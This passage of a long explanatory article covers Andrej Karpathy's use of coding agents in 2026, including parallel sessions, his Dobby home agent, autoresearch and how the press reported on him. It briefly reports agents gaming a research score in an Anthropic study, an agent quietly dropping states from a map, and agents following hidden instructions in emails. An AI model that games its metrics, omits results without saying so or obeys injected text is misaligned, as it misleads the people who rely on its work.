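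The bug is weaker evidence about the agents of 2026. Karpathy built MenuGen in 2025, so the mistake may well predate the December models, although he presented it as the kind that agents "still" made. The bug does show how easily vibe coding can spread beyond the throwaway weekend projects he first limited it to, since MenuGen took payments from strangers.

### Software 3.0 and the June post

Karpathy places these changes in a longer history of programming. In Software 1.0, people write explicit instructions. In Software 2.0, they choose the data, the goal and the design of a neural network, and training sets the network's weights. In Software 3.0, they instruct an LLM in ordinary language, and what they put in its context window serves as the program. 100 Apps Journey's *Advisor · AK* dates his essay on Software 2.0 to November 2017 and his keynote on Software 3.0 to June 2025.

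MenuGen is also his favourite example of this. After building the app, he saw that someone could give Google's Gemini a photo of a menu, ask for pictures of the dishes, and get back the same photo with the pictures added. He concluded that his app "shouldn't exist", and without it there would be no credits for an agent to misplace. In his X post about the talk, Karpathy (2026) put this point first, writing that LLMs are about much more than speeding up existing work such as coding. He mentioned agentic engineering only briefly, near the end.

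Karpathy gave the keynote four months before he told Patel that it was annoying to type requests in English, and he had called English "the hottest new programming language" as early as 2023. So his view of where programming was heading had been fairly steady for years. In December he changed his mind about how much of that future he could already use at work.

On 9 June 2026, in a comment on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 that Willison (2026) quoted, Karpathy wrote that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap" and that his own demand for it was growing substantially. He mentioned the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. His examples included dashboards, single-use apps, and a test suite ten times as large. Karpathy had joined Anthropic three weeks earlier, so he was praising his employer's product.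 The single-use apps are close to the throwaway projects for which he had originally recommended vibe coding, while a larger test suite is something an agentic engineer would ask for.

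## How did he work with agents?

In early 2026 Karpathy gave separate jobs to several agents at once and checked their results. He explained the method at different points on No Priors, partly by talking about Peter Steinberger, the programmer who created the agent program OpenClaw. Together, his remarks describe a procedure that other programmers could follow, though one person can review only so much of the agents' work.

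### Several agents at once

Karpathy's unit of work is the "macro-action", a job that he gives to an agent whole. In No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026), he contrasts asking for a line of code or a function with asking for "a new functionality". A copy of his Sequoia summary on xskill gives more examples, such as refactoring a subsystem (reorganising its code without changing what it does), researching a library or setting up a service. For the online shop, the procedure might go like this:

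1. Split the work into macro-actions that don't interfere with each other. One agent could add gift wrapping to the checkout while another improves the product search and a third compares couriers' software without editing anything. Two agents shouldn't both rewrite the shipping rule.

2. Give each agent its own copy of the repository, so that one agent's half-finished edits can't break another's tests. Worktrees do this, and Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* lists them under working in parallel.

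3. Put standing instructions, such as how to run the shop's tests, in the file that the harness loads for every session. Codex reads one called AGENTS.md and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md.

4. Start the next job while the first one runs. Guo told Karpathy that this was her instinct whenever she was waiting for an agent, and that she found it "very stressful".

5. Review each result as closely as the code matters. A change to the way the shop charges credit cards deserves a careful reading, while a chart that only the programmer will look at may need a glance.

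Separate copies prevent agents from overwriting each other's files, but their changes can still clash. For example, one agent might change the shop to store prices in cents, so that $50 becomes 5,000, while another agent, working from an older copy, adds a banner that announces free shipping when the total reaches 50. Both sets of tests pass. The edits are in different files, so the programmer can merge them without any warning, and the banner appears on an order of 50 cents. To split the work well, the programmer therefore needs some knowledge of how the parts of the program depend on each other.

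Karpathy's model for this way of working was Steinberger. He described a photo of Steinberger at a monitor covered in Codex sessions. Each took about 20 minutes if Steinberger prompted it correctly and set the model to high effort, and he moved between them handing out work. (Versolexis has "Cursor" in this passage, but Steinberger used Codex.) Karpathy also said that Steinberger had about ten repositories checked out. Steinberger's own account from October 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), differs slightly. He ran three to eight sessions in a three-by-three grid of terminals, and most of them worked in the same folder instead of each having its own copy.

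According to Silvermine AI's *Shipping at inference speed*, Steinberger later ran three to eight projects in parallel and queued requests for each. Splitting the work this way is much easier because agents on different projects can't interfere with each other. A programmer with one employer and one large codebase may not have that option.

Steinberger reviewed less code than Karpathy advised. An article on his website, steipete, is subtitled "Why I stopped reading code and started watching it stream by". In an interview with the software writer Gergely Orosz, transcribed in Versolexis' *The creator of Clawd*, Steinberger argues that code reviews are dead and that pull requests should be called "prompt requests". He prefers "closing the loop", which means giving the agent a way to test its own work.

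Silvermine AI reports that Codex converted the core of his program VibeTunnel from one programming language to another in a single five-hour run, after a two-sentence request. Earlier models had repeatedly failed at the same job. Karpathy's own examples don't include a comparison between models on the same task. However, conversion suits agents well because they can test the new program against the old one.

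### Token throughput

Karpathy wanted to keep as many agents busy as he could. He called the measure "token throughput", meaning roughly how many tokens his agents processed in a given time. He felt nervous when part of his subscription went unused, because he could have given the agents more to do. When he used up his allowance on Codex, he tried to switch to Claude.

He compared this to his time as a PhD student, when he felt nervous if his GPUs weren't running. A researcher who doesn't queue up experiments before going to bed wastes a night of computing time, and an unused subscription is a similar waste. Guo added that most engineers hadn't felt short of computing power for at least ten years. Once they could buy plenty of agent time, they were limited by their own ability to think of work and hand it out.

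The comparison helps explain his state of mind, but it makes token throughput sound like a better measure than it is. An agent that makes no progress for an hour still uses plenty of tokens. Long sessions also use more tokens than short ones for the same work, because the harness resends a growing history at each step. The 100 steps that send five million tokens in one session would send only about 2.6 million in two sessions of 50, and a programmer who split the job sensibly might get the same program.

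GPU experiments also tend to end in a number, such as a model's error rate, that a researcher can read in a second, while an agent's code may take much longer to judge. Karpathy wanted to remove himself as the bottleneck by putting in "very few tokens just once in a while" and having a huge amount happen on his behalf. He attempted this in his autoresearch project, where a measurement could replace a reviewer. For ordinary software he still recommended review, which limits how many agents are worth running.

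### How many agents can one person supervise?

Willison at first doubted that running several agents at once was very useful. In a passage quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, he wrote that the "natural bottleneck" was how fast he could review the results, and that it was hard enough to keep up with one model. He changed his mind partly by finding jobs that need little review. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, he recommends sending out a "scout", a technique he credits to the programmer Josh Bleecher Snyder. A programmer gives an agent a difficult task with no intention of using its code, to learn which files it changes and where the difficulties are.

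When code needs review, the programmer's time limits how many agents one person can keep busy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 20 minutes to do a job, and the programmer then needs 5 minutes to review the result and start the next job. Each agent needs the programmer for 5 of every 25 minutes, so five agents fill all of the programmer's time. In general, if each job runs for T minutes and then needs r minutes of the programmer's time, one person can keep (T + r)/r agents busy.

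| Agents | Review per result | Results per hour | Programmer's time in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 2.4 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 12 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 12 | 100% |
| 10 | 2 minutes | 27 | 91% |

Paying for an extra subscription to go from five agents to ten doesn't increase output here, because the programmer can still review only 12 results an hour. Each agent works for 20 minutes, then waits 25 minutes for a 5-minute review.

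Cutting the review to two minutes more than doubles the output, but more mistakes get through. Suppose one result in ten contains a serious mistake, and that a five-minute review catches 80% of those while a two-minute review catches 40%. Over an eight-hour day, the careful programmer with five agents accepts about 96 results and misses two serious mistakes. The hasty programmer with ten agents accepts about 218 and misses 13. The extra output may be worth the extra mistakes for a collection of personal apps, but not for a bank's software.

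The calculation favors the agents because it assumes that the programmer accepts every result that passes review, spends no time fixing the others or thinking up new jobs, and switches between subjects all day without slowing down. If each job takes another three minutes to describe, the limit drops from five agents to three and a half.

One person could supervise more agents if each job ran longer without needing more review. With five minutes of review per two-hour job, the limit would be 25 agents. But an agent usually changes more code in two hours than in 20 minutes, so the review would probably take longer too.

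### The "skill issue" argument

When an agent failed, Karpathy usually suspected that he had used it badly. He told Guo that the capability often seemed to be there, but he hadn't found a way to combine what was available. The instructions in his AGENTS.md file might not have been good enough, or he might not have given the agent a good enough memory tool. He found this encouraging because people can get better at using agents without waiting for a better model.

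He had a point, because a failed attempt can reflect the instructions as well as the model. In the article that Willison quoted, Steinberger said that commands in capital letters that threatened disaster worked well with Claude but badly with GPT-5. A programmer who switched from Claude to GPT-5 and kept the old prompts might blame the model for problems caused by the wording.

But nobody's instructions are perfect, so people can blame any failure on a "skill issue". The claim that agents work is testable only if someone says in advance how much effort the user must make. For example, several experienced programmers could try the same job with the same model, and if they all failed, that would count against the agent.

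Karpathy's own experience is fairly close to such a test. Claude Code bloated his programs despite his standing instructions, and he couldn't get a model to simplify microGPT even after repeated requests. He has trained neural networks for about two decades and practised with agents obsessively, so if these failures were due to a lack of skill, very few people have the skill to avoid them.

Karpathy blamed some failures on the models' training rather than on the user. He told Guo that agents still did "nonsensical things once in a while". AI companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and works best where a computer can check them, as with a program that has to pass tests. Karpathy thought that models were worse at "softer" things, such as understanding what he had in mind or knowing when to ask a question. He pointed out that a model could work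 on a programming task for hours but, when asked for a joke, would still say that scientists don't trust atoms because they make everything up. If he was right, better instructions can only partly make up for failures that come from training.

He allowed on the podcast that the technology itself might be at fault, and added "it's hard to tell". Those words appear in the No Priors transcript but not in the one on Versolexis, and they summarize his position more fairly than the confident version does. An engineer with the same tools and much less practice would presumably get less out of them, which also weakens his remark that a random engineer's working day had completely changed.

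### Dobby, the agent that ran his house

Karpathy also used agents outside programming. He uses the word "claw", after OpenClaw, for an agent that keeps running without a prompt at every step. A claw has its own workspace and a longer memory than an ordinary coding agent. In January 2026, during what he called a period of "claw psychosis", he built a claw to look after his home and named it Dobby the Elf Claw.

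Karpathy told the agent he thought he had Sonos speakers and asked it to find them. It scanned the addresses of the devices on his home network and found the speakers, which had no password. It then searched the web to work out how to send them commands, and asked Karpathy whether he wanted to try. He asked it to play something in the study, and music came out. This took about three prompts.

The agent found the lights in the same way and built a dashboard for them. Dobby eventually also controlled the heating and air conditioning, the window shades, the pool, the spa and the security system. When Karpathy wrote that it was "sleepy time", Dobby turned off all the lights. It also used an outdoor camera to detect arrivals. A simple program checked whether the picture had changed, and if it had, the video went to a Qwen model from the same family as the one in his later camera dashboard. Dobby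 then sent him a WhatsApp message with a photo, for example when a FedEx truck had pulled up.

Dobby replaced about six apps. Karpathy concluded that many apps for smart devices shouldn't exist, and that manufacturers should let agents control the devices directly. He admitted that setting up Dobby had taken some vibe coding and that he had to watch it work. Not many people would do that yet, he said, but he expected this kind of setup to become trivial within one to three years.

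He thought OpenClaw was popular partly because Steinberger had given it a personality as well as a memory. Claude Code felt to him like a teammate, whereas Codex was dry and didn't seem to care what he was building. Claude reacted more warmly to his better ideas, and he noticed that he was trying to earn its praise, "which is really weird", even though he had complained in January that the models were too eager to please.

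Karpathy didn't give Dobby access to his email or calendar. He was still "a little bit suspicious" of claws, which he considered new and unpolished, and he worried about security and privacy. He said other projects had also distracted him, but that caution was perhaps the main reason. Ma reported that other people were letting OpenClaw manage their calendars, read their files and write their emails.

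His caution makes sense. If Dobby misunderstands a request about the lights, a room may be dark for a moment. An agent with access to email could send a private document to the wrong person, which can't be undone. Strangers can also send emails containing hidden instructions, which an agent may follow. Dobby had also just shown how readily an agent will log in to something that has no password.

### From many sessions to one long run

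During 2026, the harnesses took over much of the work of coordinating agents. *The Golden Age of AI Engineering* (Embiricos and Huet, 2026), an OpenAI talk, ended with Steinberger, who now recommended better harnesses and engineering loops over managing many terminal sessions by hand. Claude Code gained "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a script that starts many subagents and collects their results. Anthropic suggests using one to convert 500 files, with each agent working in an isolated copy so that their edits don't conflict. If the user turns on a setting called ultracode, Claude plans such a workflow for every substantial task. It might run one to understand the code, another to make the change and a third to verify it. This uses more tokens and takes longer, but the programmer no longer has to split up the work or remember which agent is doing what.

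Karpathy's later examples are single, large jobs. In one, he gave Claude Opus 5 the opening of *The Lord of the Rings* and asked it for a 3D scene that runs in a web browser. According to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*, the model worked for about two hours with a budget of one million tokens, or roughly $10, and wrote 5,500 lines of code. Karpathy treated the result more as a "vibe check" than as a serious test.

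In November he tried a much bigger project, a map of the United States in the style of the strategy game *Civilization*. *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Karpathy spent seven hours running Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, which produced about 45,000 lines of code. The agent collected public data from the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and others, and fitted it to a grid of 25-kilometre hexagons. O'Shei refers to both 31 federal agencies and 31 public sources. The second description is safer because one agency can publish several datasets. He estimates that connecting so many sources would normally take weeks. Karpathy worked for Anthropic by then, so he was demonstrating his employer's product.

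Much of the difficulty in making a map like this is fitting the data together. Counties have irregular borders, so a hexagon may cover parts of two. Suppose half of a hexagon lies in a county with an average income of $50,000 and the other half in one with $70,000. If the agent weights the two by area, the hexagon gets $60,000. If nine-tenths of the hexagon's residents live in the richer half and the agent weights by population, it gets $68,000. Either figure would look reasonable on the map, so Karpathy couldn't tell which method the agent had used without reading the code or asking.

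Claude also left out a few states and territories, as Karpathy pointed out. O'Shei writes that it dropped them "quietly". If so, the omission was more serious than one the agent had reported, because the user has to discover it. A missing state is easy to see on a map, but a wrong unemployment figure for one county isn't, and O'Shei warns that it would be difficult to check every county against the original data.

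Reading all the code would be hard work too. At one line per second, without a break, 45,000 lines take twelve and a half hours, almost twice as long as the agent needed to produce them. It would be more practical to pick 30 hexagons at random and compare them with the government's figures. If 5% of the hexagons were wrong, this check would find at least one error about 79% of the time (1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79). If only one in a thousand were wrong, it would find no errors about 97% of the time. This check is good enough for a map that people explore for fun, but a government department deciding where to spend money would need to check much more.

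## How does autoresearch work, and what did it find?

Karpathy released autoresearch in early March 2026. It avoids the limits of human review by giving an agent a task that a computer can score. The agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small language model, tests each change and keeps the ones that help. In the transcript on Versolexis, Karpathy tells Guo that he only has to supply an objective, a metric and limits on what the agent can do.

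Autoresearch is Karpathy's strongest case for letting agents work without a person in the loop, because he kept a public record of the results and the agents worked on nanochat, where he had found them "net unhelpful" in October 2025. Five months later, they were making nanochat faster, but they were doing a different job. In October he wanted help writing an unusual program, while autoresearch makes small edits to a finished one and throws most of them away.

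### Three files and one score

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes a setup with a single GPU, a simplified version of nanochat and three files that matter:

- prepare.py downloads the training text and contains the code that scores the model. The agent may not change this file. If it could, it might improve its score by making the test easier.
- train.py contains the neural network and the procedure for training it. The agent may change anything here.
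- program.md contains the instructions, in ordinary English. This is the file that the person edits.

In program.md, Karpathy tells the agent what it may change, how to interpret the results and how to handle crashes. He also tells it never to stop. The software company Verdent quotes the line "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", and Karpathy adds that the human might be asleep. He also recommends turning off the harness's permission checks, since an agent that asks for approval at midnight would sit idle until morning. A careful user would do this only on a machine with nothing else of value on it.

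Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up. The program then measures how well the model predicts text that it wasn't trained on:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token)

Here p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, and B is the length of the text in bytes (roughly one per letter in English). Lower scores are better. A model that scores 1.00 could in principle compress 1,000 bytes of text into 1,000 bits, and one that scores 0.97 could compress the same text into 970. The score doesn't depend on how many different tokens the model uses, so Karpathy can use it to compare different designs.

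The time limit also makes the comparison fairer. A larger network may learn more from each page of text, but it gets through fewer pages in five minutes. But Karpathy acknowledges that people with different computers can't compare their results, because a faster chip gets through more text in that time.

### One cycle with numbers

Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* reproduces a chart from the release post. It covers 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. One of those 15 halved the batch, the amount of text that the model processes before each update to its numbers. With invented scores, that part of the night might have gone like this:

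1. The agent trains the unchanged program for five minutes. The model scores 0.998.

2. The agent reads train.py and decides to halve the batch from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. If the GPU can process 400 million tokens in five minutes, the model now gets about 1,526 updates instead of 763, though each is based on less text.

3. The agent edits the line and commits the change to its own branch, a separate line of development in the repository.

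4. The program trains a new model for five minutes, and it scores 0.990. This is lower, so the agent keeps the commit, and 0.990 becomes the score to beat.

5. Next, the agent doubles the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's numbers. The score is 0.994. That beats the original program but not the best one so far, so the agent restores the previous version and logs the failure.

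6. The agent uses the log to choose its next experiment.

At about 12 experiments an hour, the agent can run roughly 100 while its owner sleeps. Under the keep-or-undo rule, it will reject two changes that help only in combination if it tries them separately. To keep them, it has to guess that they belong together and test them in one edit.

### What the agents found in nanochat

Karpathy was already running agents on the full version of nanochat in early March. Blockchain News' *Karpathy's NanoChat Hits 2-Hour GPT-2 Training on 8x H100* reports his post saying that the agents had made 110 changes in about 12 hours. The model's error on unseen text fell from 0.862415 to 0.85803, about half a percent. The agents worked on a branch, tried ideas and merged those that helped, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Karpathy's Autoresearch*.

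The best-known result came from a longer run. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Applying all 20 to a larger model cut its training time by 11%.

That 11% refers to nanochat's "time to GPT-2". Karpathy (2025), in *nanochat*, defines this as the time that eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of 22 tests called CORE. The record fell quickly in early 2026:

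| Date | Hours | Main change | Source of the change |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point | Karpathy |
| 2 February | 2.91 | Less precise, faster arithmetic | Karpathy |
| 5 February | 2.76 | Larger batches | Karpathy |
| 4 March | 2.02 | Different training text | A user called ddudek, and Karpathy |
| 9 March | 1.80 | About 20 small changes | Autoresearch |
| Later in March | 1.65 | Second round of changes | Autoresearch |

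Switching to different training text, which a person suggested, cut the time by 27%. The two rounds of autoresearch together cut it by 18%. This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since they started after people had found the bigger savings. But it also shows a limit of autoresearch, because the public version doesn't let the agent change the training text.

Karpathy puts the cost of renting the eight GPUs at $24 an hour, so the first round saved about $5 per training run. The result matters because, according to Karpathy in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a private version of autoresearch autonomously found every improvement in the March 9 version.

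The improvement also looks real. CORE scores are noisy. Before the agents' changes, seven identical runs scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three fell short of the 0.2565 target. After the changes, five runs averaged 0.269, even though Karpathy had cut the training text by about 8%. The agents had tested their ideas on a 12-layer network, and the changes still worked on a 24-layer one.

Karpathy told Guo that he hadn't expected autoresearch to work. He had trained models like this thousands of times and thought nanochat was already fairly well tuned. The agents found several things he had missed:

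- Weight decay on the value embeddings. Weight decay shrinks a network's numbers slightly at each update so that they don't grow too large. Karpathy had forgotten to apply it to the value embeddings, tables of numbers that give the network extra information about each token.
- The Adam betas. Adam is a common rule for updating a network, and its betas control how far back it averages past gradients. A beta of 0.9 averages over roughly the last 10 updates, and one of 0.99 over roughly the last 100. Karpathy hadn't tuned them well enough.
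- A missing multiplier in attention, the part of the network that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions this one.

These are the sort of thing a thorough colleague might find in an expert's code, not new scientific ideas. Finding them is tedious because improving one setting can change the best value of another.

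### Lütke's experiments at Shopify

Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, soon tried autoresearch on an AI model, using internal company data. Kahn reports that the agent ran 37 experiments overnight and improved performance by 19%. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (Schmid, 2026) apparently describes the same night and reports that Lütke's new model outscored his previous one, which was twice as large. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so this could save a company a lot of money. However, the figures are Lütke's own, and Kahn doesn't report whether Shopify used the model.

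Lütke's other experiment is easier to assess because the code is public. It tested changes to Liquid, a program that fills web page templates with information such as product names and prices. Lütke created Liquid in 2005, and hundreds of people have worked on it since. He gave a coding agent called Pi a file of instructions and a script that ran Liquid's tests and measured its speed. Willison (2026) reports that about 120 experiments led to 93 commits. On the benchmark, Liquid became 53% faster and made 61% fewer memory allocations.

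The individual changes were small. For example, the agent stored the text for the numbers 0 to 999 so that Liquid didn't have to create it each time one appeared on a page. This saved 267 allocations per page. The agent also replaced a slow text search with a simpler one, which cut the time for reading templates by about 12%.

Willison thinks the project would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 existing tests. An agent told only to make a program faster could do so by making it skip part of its work, and the tests make that much harder. But the tests don't check whether people can still read the code, and some of the agent's edits replaced standard tools with custom code that scans text byte by byte, which is often harder to maintain.

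The 53% is a benchmark result for a proposed change. Willison wrote about the pull request two days after Lütke started, and he doesn't say that Shopify merged it. Even if Shopify adopted the change, online shops wouldn't load 53% faster, because filling in templates is only part of showing a page.

Willison has also written about Dan Woods, who used an autoresearch loop to help get a very large language model running on a laptop. This is another task with a clear score, because the agent can measure how fast the model produces text.

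### Is it just hyperparameter search?

Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose before training starts, such as the batch size and the learning rate. Software has searched for good hyperparameters automatically for many years. One popular method, Bayesian optimisation, works without an LLM by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to pick the most promising settings to try next.

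When autoresearch came out, a commenter in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure asked whether the changes in Karpathy's chart were basically all hyperparameter changes. In a later thread, kraddypatties and karpathy (2026) disagreed about whether autoresearch had reinvented hyperparameter tuning. Karpathy called that view "wrong and short-sighted", because an LLM learns from earlier experiments, uses tools and can make any change to the code. But he conceded that the agent did something resembling hyperparameter tuning when it had no more specific instructions, and he had considered calling the project "autotune".

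Other critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods for automating the design and tuning of AI models. Kahn quotes his reply that an older method for designing networks was "totally useless by comparison" with an LLM that writes code and has internet access.

The critics are right about much of what the agents found. The Adam betas are standard hyperparameters, and Bayesian optimisation might well have tuned them in fewer experiments. The value embeddings support Karpathy's case better. He had forgotten that they needed attention, and a conventional search can only adjust settings that someone has listed. An agent that reads the code can notice that something is missing.

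In the second round of autoresearch, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model as fast as possible. The agent then added two parts to nanochat's network. A "smear gate" mixes some information about the previous token into each token, and "backout" lets the network subtract part of an earlier layer's output before making its prediction. An ordinary hyperparameter search wouldn't make these changes, because they alter the program itself.

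*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists both among the improvements people had already made to modded-nanogpt, so the agent didn't invent them. It took published ideas, adapted them to a different program and checked that they helped. Researchers spend much of their time doing this, so "autotune" undersells the agent's work, but coming up with the ideas is a different skill.

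Later tests in 2026 had similar results. In Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch tried to reproduce months of human progress on training a small model. They mostly tuned hyperparameters and recovered 9.3% of the progress.

Yet agents were also setting records in the modded-nanogpt contest, known as the speedrun. By 21 April, they had been credited with four, according to METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities. METR warned of contamination, meaning that a model's training data may have included the human solutions. These results are compatible with the 9.3%, because a new record requires only one small improvement on everything people have already found, while reproducing months of progress requires many separate ideas.

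Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows how much computing a small improvement can take. The company let Codex and Claude Code work for two weeks on a version of the contest where the aim is to reach a target score in the fewest updates. The agents did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. The record fell by 2%, from 2,990 updates to 2,930. At $3 per GPU-hour, Karpathy's price for a slightly older chip, the GPU time would cost about $42,000, although Prime Intellect used otherwise idle machines.

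In June, CLS (2026) announced that an autoresearch system built by Recursive had achieved the best results on nanochat, the speedrun, and a set of tests in speeding up GPU code, without being modified for each task.

### Overfitting and Karpathy's two limits

Karpathy told Guo that autoresearch has two limits. The first is that it needs an objective measure: "If you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it." He considered GPU code a perfect fit, because the new version should behave exactly like the old one but run faster. The agent's task of adding gift wrapping to the online shop would be a poor fit. Tests can check that the option works, but no score can show whether customers will find it confusing.

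When an agent runs hundreds of experiments, some changes can score well by chance. If none of 700 changes had any effect and the scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.001, the best change would still score about 0.003 better than average, and the agent would keep it. This is a form of overfitting, in which a result fits one test but doesn't hold elsewhere. Karpathy's repeated runs on a larger model guard against it, since a change that scored well by chance is unlikely to help there too.

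Short experiments can also favour changes that don't suit larger training runs. The agent halved the batch size for its five-minute runs, but a month earlier Karpathy had doubled it for nanochat's larger model, which learned better with the bigger batch size. Copying the agent's setting straight into a big training run could have made that run slower.

Anthropic ran into a more serious problem in 2026, when nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety question: how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the two models' abilities the agents closed. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the strong one could get 80%, and the agents' method reaches 75%, they have closed three-quarters of the gap.

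The agents improved the score, but they also found ways to raise it without solving the problem, including some the researchers hadn't anticipated. Anthropic concluded that automated research was already practical where a computer could grade the outcome, and that the main bottleneck was now designing measures agents could improve without overfitting. This qualifies Karpathy's advice to step out of the loop. The person no longer has to judge each experiment but has to choose the score far more carefully, because the agent can exploit any flaw in it for as long as it runs.

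People can also stay involved by supplying ideas. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to train very small models in which the vast majority of entrants mentioned using agents. The agents made it much easier to try speculative designs that might otherwise have taken too long to build. In nanochat, a person is also involved at the end, since Karpathy can reject a faster version if it bloats the code or seems too obscure.

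Karpathy's second limit is that pushing too far ahead is of no net use, he warned, though he had plenty of ideas for going further. He said program.md describes a research organisation, and that agents could improve it by comparing the results of different versions. Guo suggested a contest to write the best version, then giving the results to a model so that it could write a better one. Karpathy also expected every leading AI company to automate research in this way. He called this "just engineering" on X, although the companies' training programs are vastly larger than the 630 lines his agent worked with.

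His most ambitious idea was to let volunteers' computers around the world run experiments, as Folding@home does for research on proteins. One volunteer might have to try 10,000 changes to find a good one, but anyone could check it with a single training run. But checking it means running a stranger's code, which could steal data or damage the machine. Karpathy thought this was solvable, but told Guo that he hadn't yet found a design he was happy with.

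## How did the press and the software industry respond?

Most reporters quoted Karpathy correctly, but their headlines often claimed more than he had. Many programmers agreed with him that coding agents had improved sharply around the end of 2025. They argued mainly about how much of a programmer's job the improvement affected. Some of the most enthusiastic support came from companies that sell coding agents.

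### The headlines

In January, The Decoder ran the headline that Karpathy now coded "mostly in English", just three months after "calling AI agents useless". "Mostly in English" is his own phrase, but he used it ruefully, writing that he was "a bit sheepishly telling the LLM what code to write" and that this hurt his ego. The claim that he had called agents useless is wrong, because his October remark that they "just don't work" was about artificial employees. The article is much better than its headline and includes most of his complaints about the models.

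NewsX quoted Karpathy's February line that agents "basically work" but left out the caveats in the same sentence and his list of what agents still needed from people. It took a subheading, "This Is What Post-AGI Feels Like", from a different post, written on 6 March, in which he also said "i didn't touch anything". Next to the February post, the subheading makes him sound as if he thought AGI had arrived, five months after he told Patel it was a decade away. NewsX did print his reply that deep technical expertise might matter even more than before.

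### "AI psychosis"

Ma's headline in Fortune described Karpathy as being in a "state of psychosis" trying to figure out what was possible. Karpathy did describe himself this way on the No Priors podcast, and repeated the word several times. In the transcript, he explains that he saw many people on Twitter trying things that sounded like good ideas, and felt extremely nervous if he wasn't at the forefront. He also said that working with agents was very rewarding because it worked and there was so much to learn. He was joking about a mixture of excitement and fear of missing out. He made the same joke about autoresearch, which he called "part code, part sci-fi, and a pinch of psychosis", with a smiley face, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of 'vibe coding,' defects*.

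"AI psychosis" also has a much more serious meaning. People use it for cases in which someone develops delusions, or sinks deeper into them, during long conversations with a chatbot. They may come to believe that the chatbot is conscious, or that it has helped them make a world-changing discovery. Psychosis is a medical term for losing touch with reality, but "AI psychosis" isn't a formal diagnosis. Nothing Karpathy told Guo suggests that he had such delusions.

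A reader who knows only the serious meaning of "psychosis" could misunderstand the Fortune headline. Ma's article adds to the risk by saying that Karpathy had been "suffering from" psychosis, although it also quotes enough of the interview to correct the impression. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, went further in the English version of *Latest! Karpathy's in-depth interview of ten thousand words* (2026), which says he has "AI psychopathy", a different condition, and quotes him in the headline as saying, "I am anxious about AI addiction". Karpathy had told Guo that agents were "very addictive", but he meant that he kept discovering new things he could do as he got better at using them.

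### Errors that spread

The Decoder's February article originally said that agents had barely worked before December 2026. The site later corrected the year to 2025, but a copy that a user posted on Peerlist on 4 March still has the wrong year. Both versions also say that agents have since become "reliable", an error that matters more than the date because few readers would notice it. Karpathy said only that they "basically work", and in March he was still complaining that they sometimes returned something totally wrong.

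Others reported his remarks inaccurately. *The Loopy Era of AI* (Dhaka, 2026) attributes to Karpathy the direct quotation "went from 80/20 to writing basically zero code myself". This combines his separate remarks about delegating 80% and about not typing, and makes the change in December look complete. The summary published with the No Priors transcript mentions only the 80%, which makes the change look less complete than he described. Ma keeps the two remarks separate, but the headline says Karpathy hasn't "written" a line of code in months, when he had said only "typed".

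### Who agreed, and who was selling

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads it at Anthropic, said in early February that he hadn't written code in over two months (Fortune, 2026), which means he stopped at about the same time as Karpathy. Fortune also reported that Claude Code was writing about 90% of its own code, and that Cherny's team had used it to build most of Claude Cowork, a version for people who don't program, in about a week and a half. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", which could mean anything from running tests to designing the training.

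*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers at both companies said AI wrote all of their code. Anthropic's company-wide figure was lower, at 70% to 90%. Both figures can be correct. If half of Anthropic's code came from engineers who used AI for all of it, and the other half from engineers who used it for 60%, the company-wide figure would be 80%. But the headline is about top engineers, so readers can infer little from it about their colleagues, and less about programmers elsewhere.

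Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, so their staff have a reason to praise them. On 24 February, the day before Karpathy wrote that agents "basically work", *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'* (Munis, 2026) reported Cherny's views under a headline saying that software engineers "could go extinct this year". The article's opening says that the job title could be gone by the end of the year, which is a smaller claim because a company can drop a title and keep the people.

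People who don't sell coding agents described a similar change. Willison wrote on 13 March of an "inflection point when coding agents got really good", though he dates it to November. The day before, he had praised "Coding After Coders: The End of Computer Programming as We Know It", a *New York Times Magazine* article by Clive Thompson, writing that it "accurately and clearly captures" the state of the industry. Thompson interviewed more than 70 developers from companies including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple.

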